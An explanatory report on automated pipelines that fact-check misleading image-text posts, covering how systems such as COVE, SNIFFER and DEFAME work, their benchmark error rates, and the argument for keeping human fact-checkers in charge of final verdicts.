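# The role of human experts when AI pipelines fact-check and explain misleading image-text posts

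## What is image-text misinformation, and why are human experts asked to keep the final say?

Image-text misinformation is a picture posted with words that together tell readers something untrue. The picture may be genuine, and the words may be harmless on their own, so the two need to be judged together as a single statement, called an image-text claim. *Fact or Fake?* (2026), a study of whether deepfake detectors (software that scans an image's pixels for traces of manipulation) help in fact-checking, also treats the claim, rather than the image alone, as the thing to check.

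Professional fact-checkers, who mostly work for independent organisations or newsrooms, check such posts and publish what they find. Now that large language models can take images as well as text as input, researchers have built software that does much of the same work. It gathers evidence about a post, returns a verdict such as "true" or "out of context", and writes an explanation for the reader. The people who build these systems commonly require that a human expert keep the final say. Whether that requirement is a good one depends on what the job involves and on what happens when the software gets a post wrong.

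### The main kinds

The easiest kind of image-text misinformation to make is the out-of-context image, a real, unaltered image with a caption that misstates its event, place, time or people. On 11 September 2026, for example, a TikTok account posted a photo of a person falling from a building with the words "we remember 911". According to the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories, the photo is real but shows a man jumping from a burning government office block in Lahore, Pakistan, on 9 May 2013 (*Fact Check*, 2026). *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites a count in which out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023. Fact-checkers choose which posts to check, so the share in circulation may differ.

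Altered images are a second kind. In October 2026 an X user posted a picture that supposedly showed George W. Bush, Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Osama bin Laden sitting together, and asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, for a yes-or-no answer on whether it was real. Lead Stories showed in another *Fact Check* (2026) that it was not. The original was taken at a Pentagon meeting on 12 September 2001, and someone had replaced Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, with bin Laden. The man identified as Cheney was Thomas White, the secretary of the army, whose face was unaltered. The post therefore combined a doctored image with a misidentification, and a tool that looks only for doctoring would have missed the misidentification.

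In the third kind, a model generates the whole picture, so there is no original. After Eid al-Fitr in 2026, an X user shared an image of Muslims praying on a highway in Abuja and blocking traffic. In *Photo of Muslims worshipping on Abuja road, AI-generated* (2026), the Nigerian fact-checkers at DUBAWA explain that the surroundings matched no place they knew in Abuja, and that the cars drove on the left, whereas Nigerians drive on the right. A second crowd across the road also seemed to be praying with Bibles. Two AI-image detectors then each returned a figure of 98%. DUBAWA ruled the claim false, which is right if the claim is that this picture shows the event. But a generated picture is not evidence either way about whether anyone prayed on an Abuja highway that week.

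### How a fact-checker works through such a post

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about how they reach and explain their decisions. Fact-checkers choose a claim, search for evidence, assign a verdict and write it up. Earlier studies had found much the same four steps around the world.

Fact-checkers must first choose what to check, because staff at an organisation such as Britain's Full Fact (2025) can go through only a tiny fraction of each day's interviews, articles and posts. Full Fact's *How we fact check* gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's lives. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which accredits fact-checking organisations, similarly requires members to select claims mainly by reach and importance (*The commitments of the Code of Principles*).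 A claim can be important without reaching many people. The Abuja post had only 13,500 views when DUBAWA took it up, but DUBAWA's staff had seen many religious crises begin as social media banter and judged the subject too sensitive to leave.

Next the fact-checker looks for the image's origin. The standard tool is reverse image search, which takes a picture as its query and returns pages containing the same picture or a near copy. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) lists TinEye, Google and Yandex as popular choices. For the falling man, Lead Stories found the uncropped photo in a Fox News article from the day of the fire, with the Associated Press caption naming the city and the date. For the Pentagon picture, Lead Stories found the original on a Defense Department site, cropped it to match the version on X and placed one above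 the other. The fact-checkers also found a second official photo of the meeting, taken from the other side of the table, that shows the same people. Neither official caption mentions Cheney.

Fact-checkers must also weigh their sources, which rarely agree on everything. The Fox News caption gave the Lahore building 13 storeys, while a Pakistani newspaper gave it nine, and the death toll was unclear in early reports. Lead Stories settled on nine storeys and 25 dead, taking the toll from later newspaper coverage and a regional government summary. These differences didn't change the verdict, but readers who catch a small mistake in a fact-check have some reason to doubt the rest of it. The IFCN code requires members to use primary sources where suitable ones exist and to check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source. Members must also present the evidence that appears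 to support the claim alongside the evidence against it and, where possible, try to contact the person who made it, though the IFCN acknowledges in the code that this is often impossible with online posts.

Reaching a verdict is less mechanical than a true-or-false label suggests. Many claims are partly correct, or correct but misleading without context, and Nakov and colleagues see helping the audience grasp such nuances as a key part of the job. For out-of-context images, according to Tonglet and colleagues, fact-checkers need to establish both the true context of the image and whether the caption is accurate. The true context is useful even when the caption is obviously false, because old photos come back with new captions. Once readers know that the picture shows Lahore in 2013, they can dismiss the next false caption as well.

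Fact-checkers remain accountable for their work after publication. IFCN members must give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. They must also correct mistakes openly and try to make sure that people who saw the original see the correction. According to its *Feedback and corrections*, Full Fact marks any change on the article, shares major changes on the channels that carried the original, and explains what went wrong when the error was serious. Rules like these exist because human fact-checkers also make mistakes, and they give readers a named organisation that has to answer for them.

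### Pipelines, misses and false alarms

An automated fact-checking pipeline is a chain of software steps, most of them run by language models, that gathers evidence on a claim and returns a verdict with an explanation. The steps closely follow those of human fact-checkers. In Warren and colleagues' outline, software detects claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, predicts whether the claim is true and generates an explanation. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) assigns each job to a separate program built largely around a language model: one extracts the factual claims from a text, another fetches relevant passages, a third compares the two, and the last writes a report with citations. Pipelines for image-text claims add a search that starts from the picture. COVE, built by Tonglet and colleagues, first works out the image's true context and then tests the caption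 against it. Some pipelines can also decline to decide, either by returning "not enough evidence" or by passing the claim to a human, which is called referral.

When a pipeline does decide, it can make two kinds of error. A miss is a false or miscaptioned claim that passes as true, as would happen if the pipeline accepted the Lahore photo with the words "we remember 911". If it instead labelled the same photo out of context when paired with the Associated Press's 2013 caption, that would be a false alarm, meaning a true claim labelled false or out of context. A system that treats every mismatch with its evidence as a sign of deception could easily reject an honest caption over a detail that has nothing to do with what the picture shows, such as the agency's figure of 13 storeys.

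### The argument for an assistant and no more

In their ethics statement, Tonglet and colleagues argue that automated fact-checking methods should "only be used as complementary assistants to a human FC expert", where FC stands for fact-checking. They reason that these methods still make errors, and that labelling misinformation as true, or true content as misinformation, does great harm. They include their own system in this, since the context it predicts is far from good enough and it catches only about three in four out-of-context captions on real-world posts.

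They link misses and false alarms with "vice-versa" and do not say which is worse. The one figure in the statement concerns misses, although false alarms were more common in the paper's own results on real-world images. A developer could not learn from the statement which way to tune a system when reducing one kind of error increases the other.

The two premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A machine's harmful errors justify putting an expert over it only if the expert catches a good part of them. An expert who approves the verdicts without checking them mostly adds delay. Experts also never reach some posts, and reach others too late. Nakov and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the spread of some viral claims took place within ten minutes of posting. During those ten minutes, the realistic alternative to a fallible machine verdict is no verdict, and an unlabelled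 falsehood also does harm. Tonglet and colleagues argue neither point. An ethics statement is too short for a full defence, so the omission doesn't invalidate the rule, but the rule still rests on two empirical assumptions, that experts correct the machine and that waiting for them does less harm than acting without them.

The rule that humans keep the final say is older than COVE. Nakov and colleagues' 2021 review of the field, which covered only text, drew on interviews that Full Fact had held with fact-checkers from 24 organisations. Most of those fact-checkers did not expect tools that automate the verdict to come into use in the foreseeable future, and some thought that no machine could ever supply the intuition and creativity the work takes. Nakov and colleagues' own objection was that fact-checkers have an effect only if readers trust them, no automated method will be free of mistakes,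 and an organisation that publishes a wrong fact-check risks serious harm to its reputation. They thought such tools might be more valuable internally, presenting evidence, reasoning and a conclusion to a human who then writes the article.

This argument differs from the one in COVE but reaches nearly the same conclusion. In the 2021 version, the damage falls on the publisher, so the argument applies to anyone with a reputation for accuracy to lose. That gives Full Fact a strong reason to keep a person between the software and the public. The reason is much weaker for a social media platform whose chatbot gives verdicts under posts, like the one the X user wanted on the bin Laden picture.

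Researchers have never settled on the view that AI should only assist human fact-checkers. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined how the introductions of 100 highly cited papers described the intended uses of their systems. In 22% of the papers, one aim was to automate fact-checking fully, and in 18%, one aim was to help professional or citizen journalists write fact-checks. The study also counted narratives, meaning each separate account of intended use within a paper, and 13.7% of these proposed replacing human fact-checkers. The intended use was vague in 56% of the papers, including 14% where it was unclear whether the system was meant to replace fact-checkers or help them.

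The systems proposed to replace professionals were also limited. Among the papers that sought to do this, 81% relied on classification, the step that attaches a label, and only 31% included any retrieval of evidence, the step that the Lahore and Pentagon checks depended on. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that recent papers may not yet have gathered enough citations to make their list, so these figures describe what an earlier generation of systems was designed to do.

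Papers from 2026 repeat the COVE position and add new reasons for it. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, trained a multimodal model to find details in AI-generated images that clash with the accompanying claim, and the Abuja picture is their opening example. They intend the system to "assist rather than replace professional fact-checkers" and want expert review in any public deployment. They worry that the model's knowledge may be outdated or culturally biased, especially for regions and languages that its training data covers poorly. The agreement with earlier work is partly due to shared authors, since Tonglet and Gurevych also wrote COVE and Nakov led the 2021 survey.

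Gaddam and colleagues at George Mason University, who are outside that circle, reach a similar view, although they tested their system, TRUST Agents, only on short political statements without images. They write that it "is not intended to replace human judgment" and worry that people may over-trust a verifier that looks more reliable than it is. They say it could assist journalists, moderators, researchers and ordinary end users, and they ask for human oversight but not for an expert, which is a looser condition than the one in COVE. An end user who reads a cited report on a phone can inspect the evidence, as Gaddam and colleagues want, but may not know how to trace a photograph to its source.

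## How does a pipeline reach its verdict and write its explanation?

How much of a pipeline's output a reader can check depends on what evidence the pipeline collects and how much of it the explanation includes. Some pipelines search the web for the picture's history, while others only look for a conflict between the picture and the caption. One pipeline, COVE, works out where the picture came from before it judges the caption.

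### From a picture to its context

Suppose someone gives COVE the photo of the man falling from the Lahore office block, with the words "we remember 911". COVE has six steps, and the first three collect evidence in parallel.

COVE first runs the picture through Google's reverse image search, which returns captions from pages that carry the same picture or part of it, along with "visual entities", labels such as the names of people and places that Google associates with it. COVE also searches with the post's caption as the query and keeps the captions of any pictures nearly identical to the one in the post. It compares pictures using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar content gets similar numbers. For the Lahore photo, the best result would be the Associated Press caption with the city and the date.

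COVE decides some claims at this search step. It labels a claim accurate if the post's caption matches, word for word, a caption that reverse image search found with the picture, or if a search for the caption returns a nearly identical picture. If the caption search finds exactly the same caption on a clearly different picture, COVE labels the post out of context. The shortcuts to "accurate" can fail because people copy hoaxes. If an earlier post had put the same words under the Lahore photo, COVE could label the new post accurate. Tonglet and colleagues acknowledge that some web captions contain misinformation and that COVE does not filter out unreliable sites. When they reviewed 200 cases from each of their two test sets, they traced only one error to a shortcut, and it was not on a real-world post. For the real-world posts, however, COVE had only page titles to match against, so an exact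 match with a copied caption was unlikely.

Many of the later steps depend on the search finding something. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024), the paper that COVE builds on, reports that Google's reverse image search returned usable pages for only 66% of the pictures known to have an earlier version online. When the search fails, a human fact-checker would try another search engine or a keyword search. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes a pipeline that combines text search with reverse image search, also reports occasional empty results, including for graphic pictures. A search for a photo of a man falling from a burning building might well return nothing.

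The second step looks for Wikipedia entries that match something in the picture. The candidates are names in the caption and the five closest matches from an index of six million entities. COVE keeps a candidate if its name fits the picture well enough or, failing that, if the picture resembles an image on its Wikipedia page. The burning office block in the Lahore photo, for example, might wrongly match the entry for the World Trade Center. In Tonglet and colleagues' review, irrelevant Wikipedia entities accounted for a third of the errors on real-world posts, and the problem was worst for African and South Asian pictures.

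In the third step, a multimodal model called LlavaNext describes the whole picture and then the people in it. An object detector picks out items such as flags, vehicles and buildings, and LlavaNext answers a preset question about each, such as which building it is.

COVE tries to establish what the picture shows only in its fourth step. It gives the collected evidence to Llama 3, a text-only language model, which answers a question about each of seven items: the source (whoever took the picture or first published it), the date, the location, the motivation for taking it, the people, the things and the event. The first four come from the "5 Pillars", a checklist for journalists whose remaining item is whether anyone has used the picture before. For each question, COVE passes on up to ten web captions, preferring those with the most names of the relevant kind, or the most dates when the question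 is about the date. Llama 3 must answer "unknown" if the evidence doesn't contain the answer. It doesn't receive the picture, so it can't use any detail that the captions left out.

The fifth step fills in only missing dates and locations. If COVE had found that the photo showed a fire at a government building in Lahore but had no date, Llama 3 would write up to three questions, such as when the fire happened. COVE would fetch a Wikipedia passage for each question, and Llama 3 would try to infer the date from the answers.

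In the sixth step, Llama 3 compares the caption with the predicted context, again without the picture. It has to work out that "911" refers to the attacks of September 2001 and that Lahore in 2013 doesn't fit. It is instructed to reason in detail and then answer "accurate", "out-of-context", or "unknown" with a lean towards one or the other. To score COVE, Tonglet and colleagues counted a lean as a full verdict and replaced a plain "unknown" with the label that COVE predicted most often. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where every case needs a label, but in a newsroom it would hide the cases that most need referral to an expert.

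The human receives a verdict, a short passage of reasoning and up to seven statements about the picture. In Tonglet and colleagues' example, the caption places a picture in Indonesia, while the predicted context gives a city in Malta, along with a source and a date missing from the caption. The prompts do not require Llama 3 to name the page behind each answer, so an expert might read "Lahore, 2013" without a link to the Fox News article that would confirm it in a minute. Tonglet and colleagues also tested a version in which a small trained classifier performs the last step and gives a label with no reasoning.

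### Other ways to reach a verdict

*SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) skips the full context and looks directly for a mismatch between the picture and the caption. In the internal check, a multimodal model compares the two, with the help of names that Google's entity detector attaches to the picture. In the external check, SNIFFER's language model reads text from pages that carry the picture and judges whether that text supports the caption. The two checks can disagree, so SNIFFER runs the language model once more on both results to get one verdict and one explanation.

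In a published example, the caption names the British politician Nick Clegg and two colleagues, but the photo shows the tennis player Tim Henman. The internal check detected the mismatch, and the external check added that the pages carrying the photo were about another tennis player's funeral. In a second example, a caption about the pope's arrival in Ciudad Juárez appeared under the wrong picture. SNIFFER passed it, explaining only that the image was "rightly used".

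SNIFFER's training helps to explain that one-line answer. Qi and colleagues had no ready dataset of mismatched news photos with written explanations, so they generated one. They took photo-caption pairs in which a program had swapped the original news photo for a similar one. They gave GPT-4 the captions of both photos and a rough description of the new photo, and asked for the single most likely inconsistency, written as if it had seen the photo. The answers follow a template that names the inconsistent element, such as the person, and gives its value in the caption and in the image. For correct pairs, the training answer was a stock sentence of approval. The internal check therefore learned to name one difference or none.

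*MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2025) has several copies of a multimodal model argue about the claim. A reverse image search finds the top three pages that carry the picture, and a language model summarises them. Each copy forms its own opinion, then reads another copy's answer and replies to it. The prompts tell each copy to look for errors of place, time or person in the other's argument and not to agree without giving reasons. The debate ends when the copies agree or after three rounds. A version with a judge and one with a designated sceptic both did worse than an open debate in which either side could change its position. Accuracy was slightly higher when the prompts led each copy to treat its opponent as a human.

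The prompts also state that the image is real and not digitally altered. That is true of the Lahore photo but false of the Pentagon picture with bin Laden in it, so a debate about the Pentagon picture would start from a false premise. The system also discards non-English pages, which would rule out any Urdu coverage of the Lahore fire.

Of the five systems, *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) most resembles a fact-checker's routine. A multimodal model builds up a report on the claim and rereads it at every stage. It first plans which tools to use, choosing among web search, image search, reverse image search and a geolocation tool that estimates the country. It then runs them, summarises the findings, reasons step by step about the claim and picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system returns to planning, for up to three rounds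 in all. Finally, the model condenses the report into a short justification with hyperlinks.

One claim in their tests was that a picture showed the Slovak prime minister Robert Fico "being dragged into a car after being shot". GPT-4o, the model DEFAME uses, rejected the claim for lack of evidence when it had no search tools. With them, DEFAME found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera that supported the claim. The geolocation tool pointed to Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave this little weight and reached the right verdict. When Braun and colleagues removed one tool at a time on a benchmark of image-text claims, performance fell most without reverse image search, by about ten percentage points.

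DEFAME can also stop too soon. Braun and colleagues found cases where it accepted a claim after finding an image that matched the words but was not the one in the post. The words "we remember 911" could cause this error, since an image search could easily return genuine photos of people falling from the World Trade Center. DEFAME also cannot read Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, because those platforms restrict automated access, so it misses many of the places where a picture may first have appeared. It relies on multiple sources and the search engine's ranking for source quality.

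MIC, a small model from Zeng and colleagues (2026), looks for the clashing detail using only its existing world knowledge, without searching. Its training data pair each of 4,406 news captions with the authentic photo and with an AI-edited copy in which one detail is wrong. When MIC judges a pair inconsistent, it fills in four fields. The second stage of training rewarded each field separately.

| Output | What the model writes | How training scores it |
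|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Consistent or inconsistent | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Type of inconsistency | One of nine, such as flag, clothing, signage or architecture | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Visual evidence | A description of the detail that clashes | Similarity to a reference description |
| World knowledge | The fact that makes the detail wrong for this claim | Similarity to a reference explanation |

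The model also earns a reward of 1 if its answer has all the required fields in a readable format, and 0 otherwise. The total is a weighted sum of the five rewards. When the picture and claim are consistent, only the format and verdict rewards count, because there is no clash to describe. The model writes eight answers for each picture-claim pair. Training subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward, divides by their standard deviation, and makes the answers that beat the average more likely. Before this stage, the model had already learned the format and the basic task from worked examples.

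The visual-evidence and world-knowledge rewards are the weaker ones. They compare the embedding of the model's sentence with that of a reference sentence, so they measure how similar the two texts are, not whether the model's sentence is true of the picture. A sentence with "left" where the reference has "right" could still score highly, although that word was what mattered in the Abuja case. In nine of the 30 MIC failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, the model gave the wrong country or brand, and in five it described a feature that was not in the image. These rewards could have done little to discourage such errors, though the analysis does not show that the rewards caused them.

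COVE, MAD-Sherlock and DEFAME can use a newer language model without retraining, which matters because most of the models in them were already old by 2026. SNIFFER and MIC rely on training for one task, so a new model would need the same training.

### Which explanations an expert can check

SNIFFER and MIC explain a negative verdict by pointing to an inconsistency. COVE recovers the picture's context and bases its verdict on it. An expert can check both kinds of explanation, but in different ways.

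An expert can quickly check the kind of inconsistency that MIC reports. In the Abuja picture, the visual evidence was the side of the road the cars used, which an expert can confirm by looking, and the world knowledge was Nigeria's driving rule, which an expert can confirm in any travel guide. This works only when MIC rejects a post. When MIC finds nothing wrong, it enters "None" in the last three fields, which leaves an expert little to test. The absence of a visible inconsistency also does not show that the event took place, since an image generator could have put the cars on the correct side.

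A model can also point to an inconsistency that sounds convincing but is wrong. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, a genuine photo of passengers stranded outside Guangzhou railway station. GPT-4V rejected it because the crowd looked too orderly and no tracks or trains were visible. An expert might not be able to settle the matter from the photo alone. For the same photo, SNIFFER had retrieved pages describing passengers stranded at that station by snow around Chinese New Year, and it accepted the caption.

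A recovered context consists of statements about the picture that are true or false whatever the caption says. An expert can check "Lahore, 9 May 2013" by looking for the original publication, without relying on the pipeline's reasoning. The context can support a true caption as well as refute a false one. It also remains useful when the picture is reposted with a new caption, and in a small study COVE's context helped students judge such captions more than SNIFFER's explanations did. In a typical case from Tonglet and colleagues' 2024 paper, a photo that supposedly showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021 came from a US plane in the Philippines in 2013. An explanation that said only "this is not an Indian plane" would not help readers judge the next false caption.

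A wrong context, however, reads as smoothly as a right one, and COVE's output does not show which page an answer came from. DEFAME provides links, but its report has no fixed list of facts about the picture, so an expert may have to read a long document to find out whether anyone established the date. The most useful output for checking would probably be COVE's seven items with a link beside each one.

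The debate format produces weaker evidence than its length suggests. Lakara and colleagues print an explanation for a photo of a banner against the blacklisting of trade unionists, with a caption about a protest at a Crossrail construction site in London. The explanation correctly accepts the claim after noting that the banner, the caption and the news summary all concern blacklisting, and that a union official had given evidence about Crossrail. But it never establishes when or where the photo was taken, so an old picture of the same banner at another protest would have passed the same test. It also includes a remark to the other debater that "your reasoning is logically sound", which gives an expert no information about the picture.

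Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with adequate grounds. Their task is slightly different, because the system receives only a picture and has to judge whether the situation it shows is factual. They counted a case as a success only if the verdict was right and the response gave sufficient evidence for the decisive fact. GPT-5.5 was right about three times in four, both when it judged the pictures directly and when it had search tools and up to 24 actions per picture. However, the tools raised the share of all cases that met the stricter standard from 3.7% to 50.5%.

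The investigation barely changed how often the verdict was right, but it gave an expert much better evidence to check. Part of that improvement comes from the test's design, since a model without search tools can hardly cite a source. The grades also came from another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even with tools, about a third of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts lacked sufficient grounds, and an expert who approves a verdict because it sounds right would approve those too.

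### Why pixel detectors cannot settle the question

Moderation teams and some pipelines also use deepfake detectors, which estimate from an image's pixels whether a generator or an editing tool produced it. This doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because a claim can be false when the picture is genuine, as with the Lahore photo, or true when the picture is generated. Wang and colleagues included true claims with generated pictures in their benchmark by generating pictures of documented situations and labelling them as supported.

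*Fact or Fake?* tested whether detectors help with fact-checking. The researchers ran five detectors on two benchmarks of image-text claims, MMFakeBench and DGM4. They also built a fact-checking pipeline that searches for evidence on the text and the image separately, then has a sceptic and a supporter debate the findings before a judge. Language models play all three roles. A hybrid version added the detector's label and confidence score to the evidence used in both the search and the debate.

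The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the system's positive labels that are correct) with recall. Adding a detector to the pipeline lowered its score on both datasets. On MMFakeBench, the detectors alone scored between 0.25 and 0.53, the pipeline scored 0.81, and the hybrid of the two scored 0.74. On DGM4, the detectors scored between 0.33 and 0.49, the pipeline 0.55, and the hybrid 0.51.

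On MMFakeBench, the hybrid of pipeline and detector made more misses and more false alarms than the pipeline alone. The researchers attribute this to the kind of false claims in the benchmark, most of which are false because of their words or because the words don't match the picture. Given a genuine photo with a false caption, a detector will correctly return "real", which the pipeline can then treat as support for the claim. DGM4 contains more doctored faces, which should suit detectors better, but the altered areas are often small and the detectors frequently missed them.

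The drop of 0.04 on DGM4 is weak evidence because the pipeline already performed poorly there. The five detectors also use established designs, and a better one might reduce performance less. But even a perfect detector would label the Lahore photo "real". Zeng and colleagues add that generators keep improving, so detectors must keep improving too, and that a correct "AI-generated" label still doesn't identify what in the picture conflicts with the claim.

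Detectors can help in a narrower set of cases, where the claim is about the picture itself. When the X user asked whether the photo of Bush with bin Laden was real, for example, evidence of manipulation would bear directly on the answer. The hybrid in *Fact or Fake?* received the detector's output for every claim. The researchers did not test a pipeline that consults a detector only when the picture's authenticity is in dispute.

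## How often are the pipelines wrong, and in which direction?

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Two pipelines with the same accuracy can therefore fail in opposite ways, one by passing false captions and the other by rejecting true ones. Recall shows the difference if researchers report it separately for accurate and out-of-context captions.

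### The same accuracy, opposite errors

Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE and its competitors on two test sets. Half the posts in each set are accurate and half are out of context, so guessing would score about 50%. For NewsCLIPpings, a program made the out-of-context half by pairing news captions with the wrong news photos. 5Pils-OOC is closer to what fact-checkers face. It has 624 pictures, mostly from East Africa and South Asia, that three fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each picture appears once with the false caption that had circulated and once with an accurate caption, which GPT-4 wrote from the fact-checkers' findings. The competitors included SNIFFER and two classifiers, RED-DOT and AITR, which learn to label a post from embeddings of the picture, the caption and the retrieved evidence.

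| System | Synthetic: accurate captions accepted (%) | Synthetic: out-of-context captions caught (%) | Real: accurate captions accepted (%) | Real: out-of-context captions caught (%) | Real: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 87.3 | 93.3 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| AITR | 94.8 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 23.9 | 52.6 |
| SNIFFER | 92.3 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 26.1 | 56.3 |
| COVE with a trained classifier | 84.0 | 91.8 | 47.6 | 65.9 | 56.7 |
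| COVE with Llama 3 | 83.5 | 89.9 | 33.0 | 83.3 | 58.2 |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the correct context | 97.1 | 93.1 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 95.9 |

Every system did well on both kinds of synthetic caption. On the real posts, the accuracies of SNIFFER and COVE with Llama 3 were within two percentage points of each other, but their errors were nearly opposite. SNIFFER rejected about 85 of the 624 accurate captions and accepted about 461 of the 624 out-of-context ones. COVE rejected about 418 accurate captions and accepted about 104 out-of-context ones.

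An editor could therefore place little trust in each system's most common verdict. In this test, SNIFFER was right 54% of the time when it approved a caption, and COVE was right 55% of the time when it rejected one. Their rarer verdicts were somewhat more reliable, with SNIFFER's rejections and COVE's approvals both right about 66% of the time.

The results in the table come from older models, Llama 3 from 2024 and the multimodal model inside SNIFFER from 2023, so they can't be used to estimate how often pipelines err today.

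The scoring also caused part of COVE's bias, because it turned each plain "unknown" into COVE's most common label. With Llama 3, that label was "out of context", which COVE gave to about three quarters of the real posts. Some of these 418 false alarms may therefore have been cases where the model gave no verdict. The ethics statement's figure of three in four out-of-context captions caught matches neither version of COVE, since one caught 65.9% and the other 83.3%.

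A pipeline's design can shift its errors between rejecting accurate captions and accepting misleading ones, even when the model and the evidence stay the same. On a validation sample from the synthetic set, COVE accepted 86.8% of accurate captions and caught 89.8% of out-of-context ones. Tonglet and colleagues then removed the step that works out the picture's context and gave Llama 3 the raw evidence instead. This version accepted 94.9% of accurate captions but caught only 60.7% of out-of-context ones.

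### Results by class in 2026

The AVerImaTeC shared task, which reported its results at a workshop in March 2026, is one of the few recent competitions on real image-text claims. Entrants had to find evidence for each claim, give a verdict and justify it. The best system, HUMANE, scored 54.6% for its verdicts, and the organisers' baseline scored 11.4%. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second with 53.7%. The system runs every search method on every claim rather than letting a model choose among them, and it uses Gemini 3 Pro to reach the verdict.

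These scores look low because a verdict counts only if another language model judges its evidence close enough to what human annotators collected. On the 152 claims of the development set, the second-placed system chose the right label 90.1% of the time, but only 44.7% of its verdicts counted. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026), whose system came sixth, argue in *REVEAL* that this rule obscures how well a system spots misinformation in practice. That is fair if only the label matters, but the stricter score is more useful to an expert who has to publish the verdict and so needs the evidence as well.

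The 90.1% score is lower than the 92.8% a program would have achieved by answering "refuted" every time, because 141 of the 152 claims were false. The system recognised 94% of the false claims, three of the four true ones, and one of the six for which the evidence was insufficient. With only four true claims, one more mistake would have cut recall on them from 75% to 50%. The test therefore shows that the system rarely accepts false claims, but gives almost no indication of how often it rejects true ones.

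*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has larger samples of each class, but it tests older models. The researchers matched claims checked by the American site Snopes with the original social media posts and kept 1,268 for testing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged the text of each post, first alone and then with the evidence that the Snopes article had used. Without evidence it recognised 76.2% of the true claims and 7.5% of the false ones. With evidence it recognised 95.6% and 84.0%. Two small open models improved much less, and even with the evidence they labelled only about a quarter of the false claims as false.

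The evidence had the opposite effect on unproven claims, lowering GPT-4o-mini's recall from 49.3% to 31.0%. With the evidence, the model gave a firm verdict on more than two thirds of the claims that Snopes had left open. This is a serious weakness for a newsroom that relies on referral, because those posts should go to a person. When pipelines using the same model had to find their own evidence on the open web, the best of three reached 57.8% accuracy.

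The most informative recent test is *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of claims with text, images and videos that grows by a thousand claims every quarter. Half of each batch is "intact" (acceptable as presented), and half is "compromised" (false, miscaptioned or misleading by omission). Models rate each claim from −1 (compromised) to +1 (intact), and the error is the squared distance from the reference rating. A complete reversal gives an error of 4, and answering "not enough information" on a clear case gives an error of 1. The table gives the average error on claims from the first quarter of 2026, which are newer than the training data of every model listed.

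| System | Intact claims, no search | Compromised claims, no search | Intact claims, web search | Compromised claims, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.059 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
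| DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.440 | 0.123 |

Without web search, every model in the table did worse on intact claims than on compromised ones, and four of the five did worse than if they had answered "not enough information" each time. Search mostly corrected this, but not evenly across models. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was equivalent to reversing the verdict on about one in six intact claims, compared with one in thirty compromised claims. Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the two were about equal, equivalent to reversing one in 25 and one in 20. Gemma 4, a smaller open model, did worse on compromised claims.

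With search, Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, sorting 90.5% of claims correctly into three classes compared with 89.6%. But Gemini 3 Flash had the larger average error because its mistakes were more often severe.

DEFAME, the pipeline that rereads its own report at each stage, made Claude Opus 4.6 better at catching compromised claims but much worse at accepting intact ones. The overall error rose from 0.183 to 0.282, but a team that measured only how much misinformation the system caught would have counted this as progress. Loki, another specialised pipeline, did far worse on the same model, with an average error of 3.195 on intact claims, which is close to rejecting all of them.

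The figures come from single runs and combine results for images, videos and plain text. On claims with images, Claude Opus 4.6 with search had an error of 0.134, lower than its overall error. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 the highest acceptable error, and none of the systems met that standard. Developers have since released newer models.

Adding images to the written evidence does not reliably help either. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026), a study from Soongsil University, tested this on text claims whose evidence included images, and accuracy fell for all four models. GPT-4o went from 64.2% to 63.5% with the image that fact-checkers had used, and to 63.0% with an image retrieved by search. Llama 3.2 lost the most, dropping from 49.6% to 41.2% with the retrieved image.

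The researchers addressed this by adding a second model that first judges whether the image is needed, then passes its reasoning to the model that gives the verdict. Without that step, the verdict model labelled too many claims as refuted. Adding it raised the number of true claims recognised from 205 to 457, and the number of times the model correctly withheld judgement from 220 to 312. False alarms fell without any change to the evidence, but both systems used small, open models, so stronger ones may gain less.

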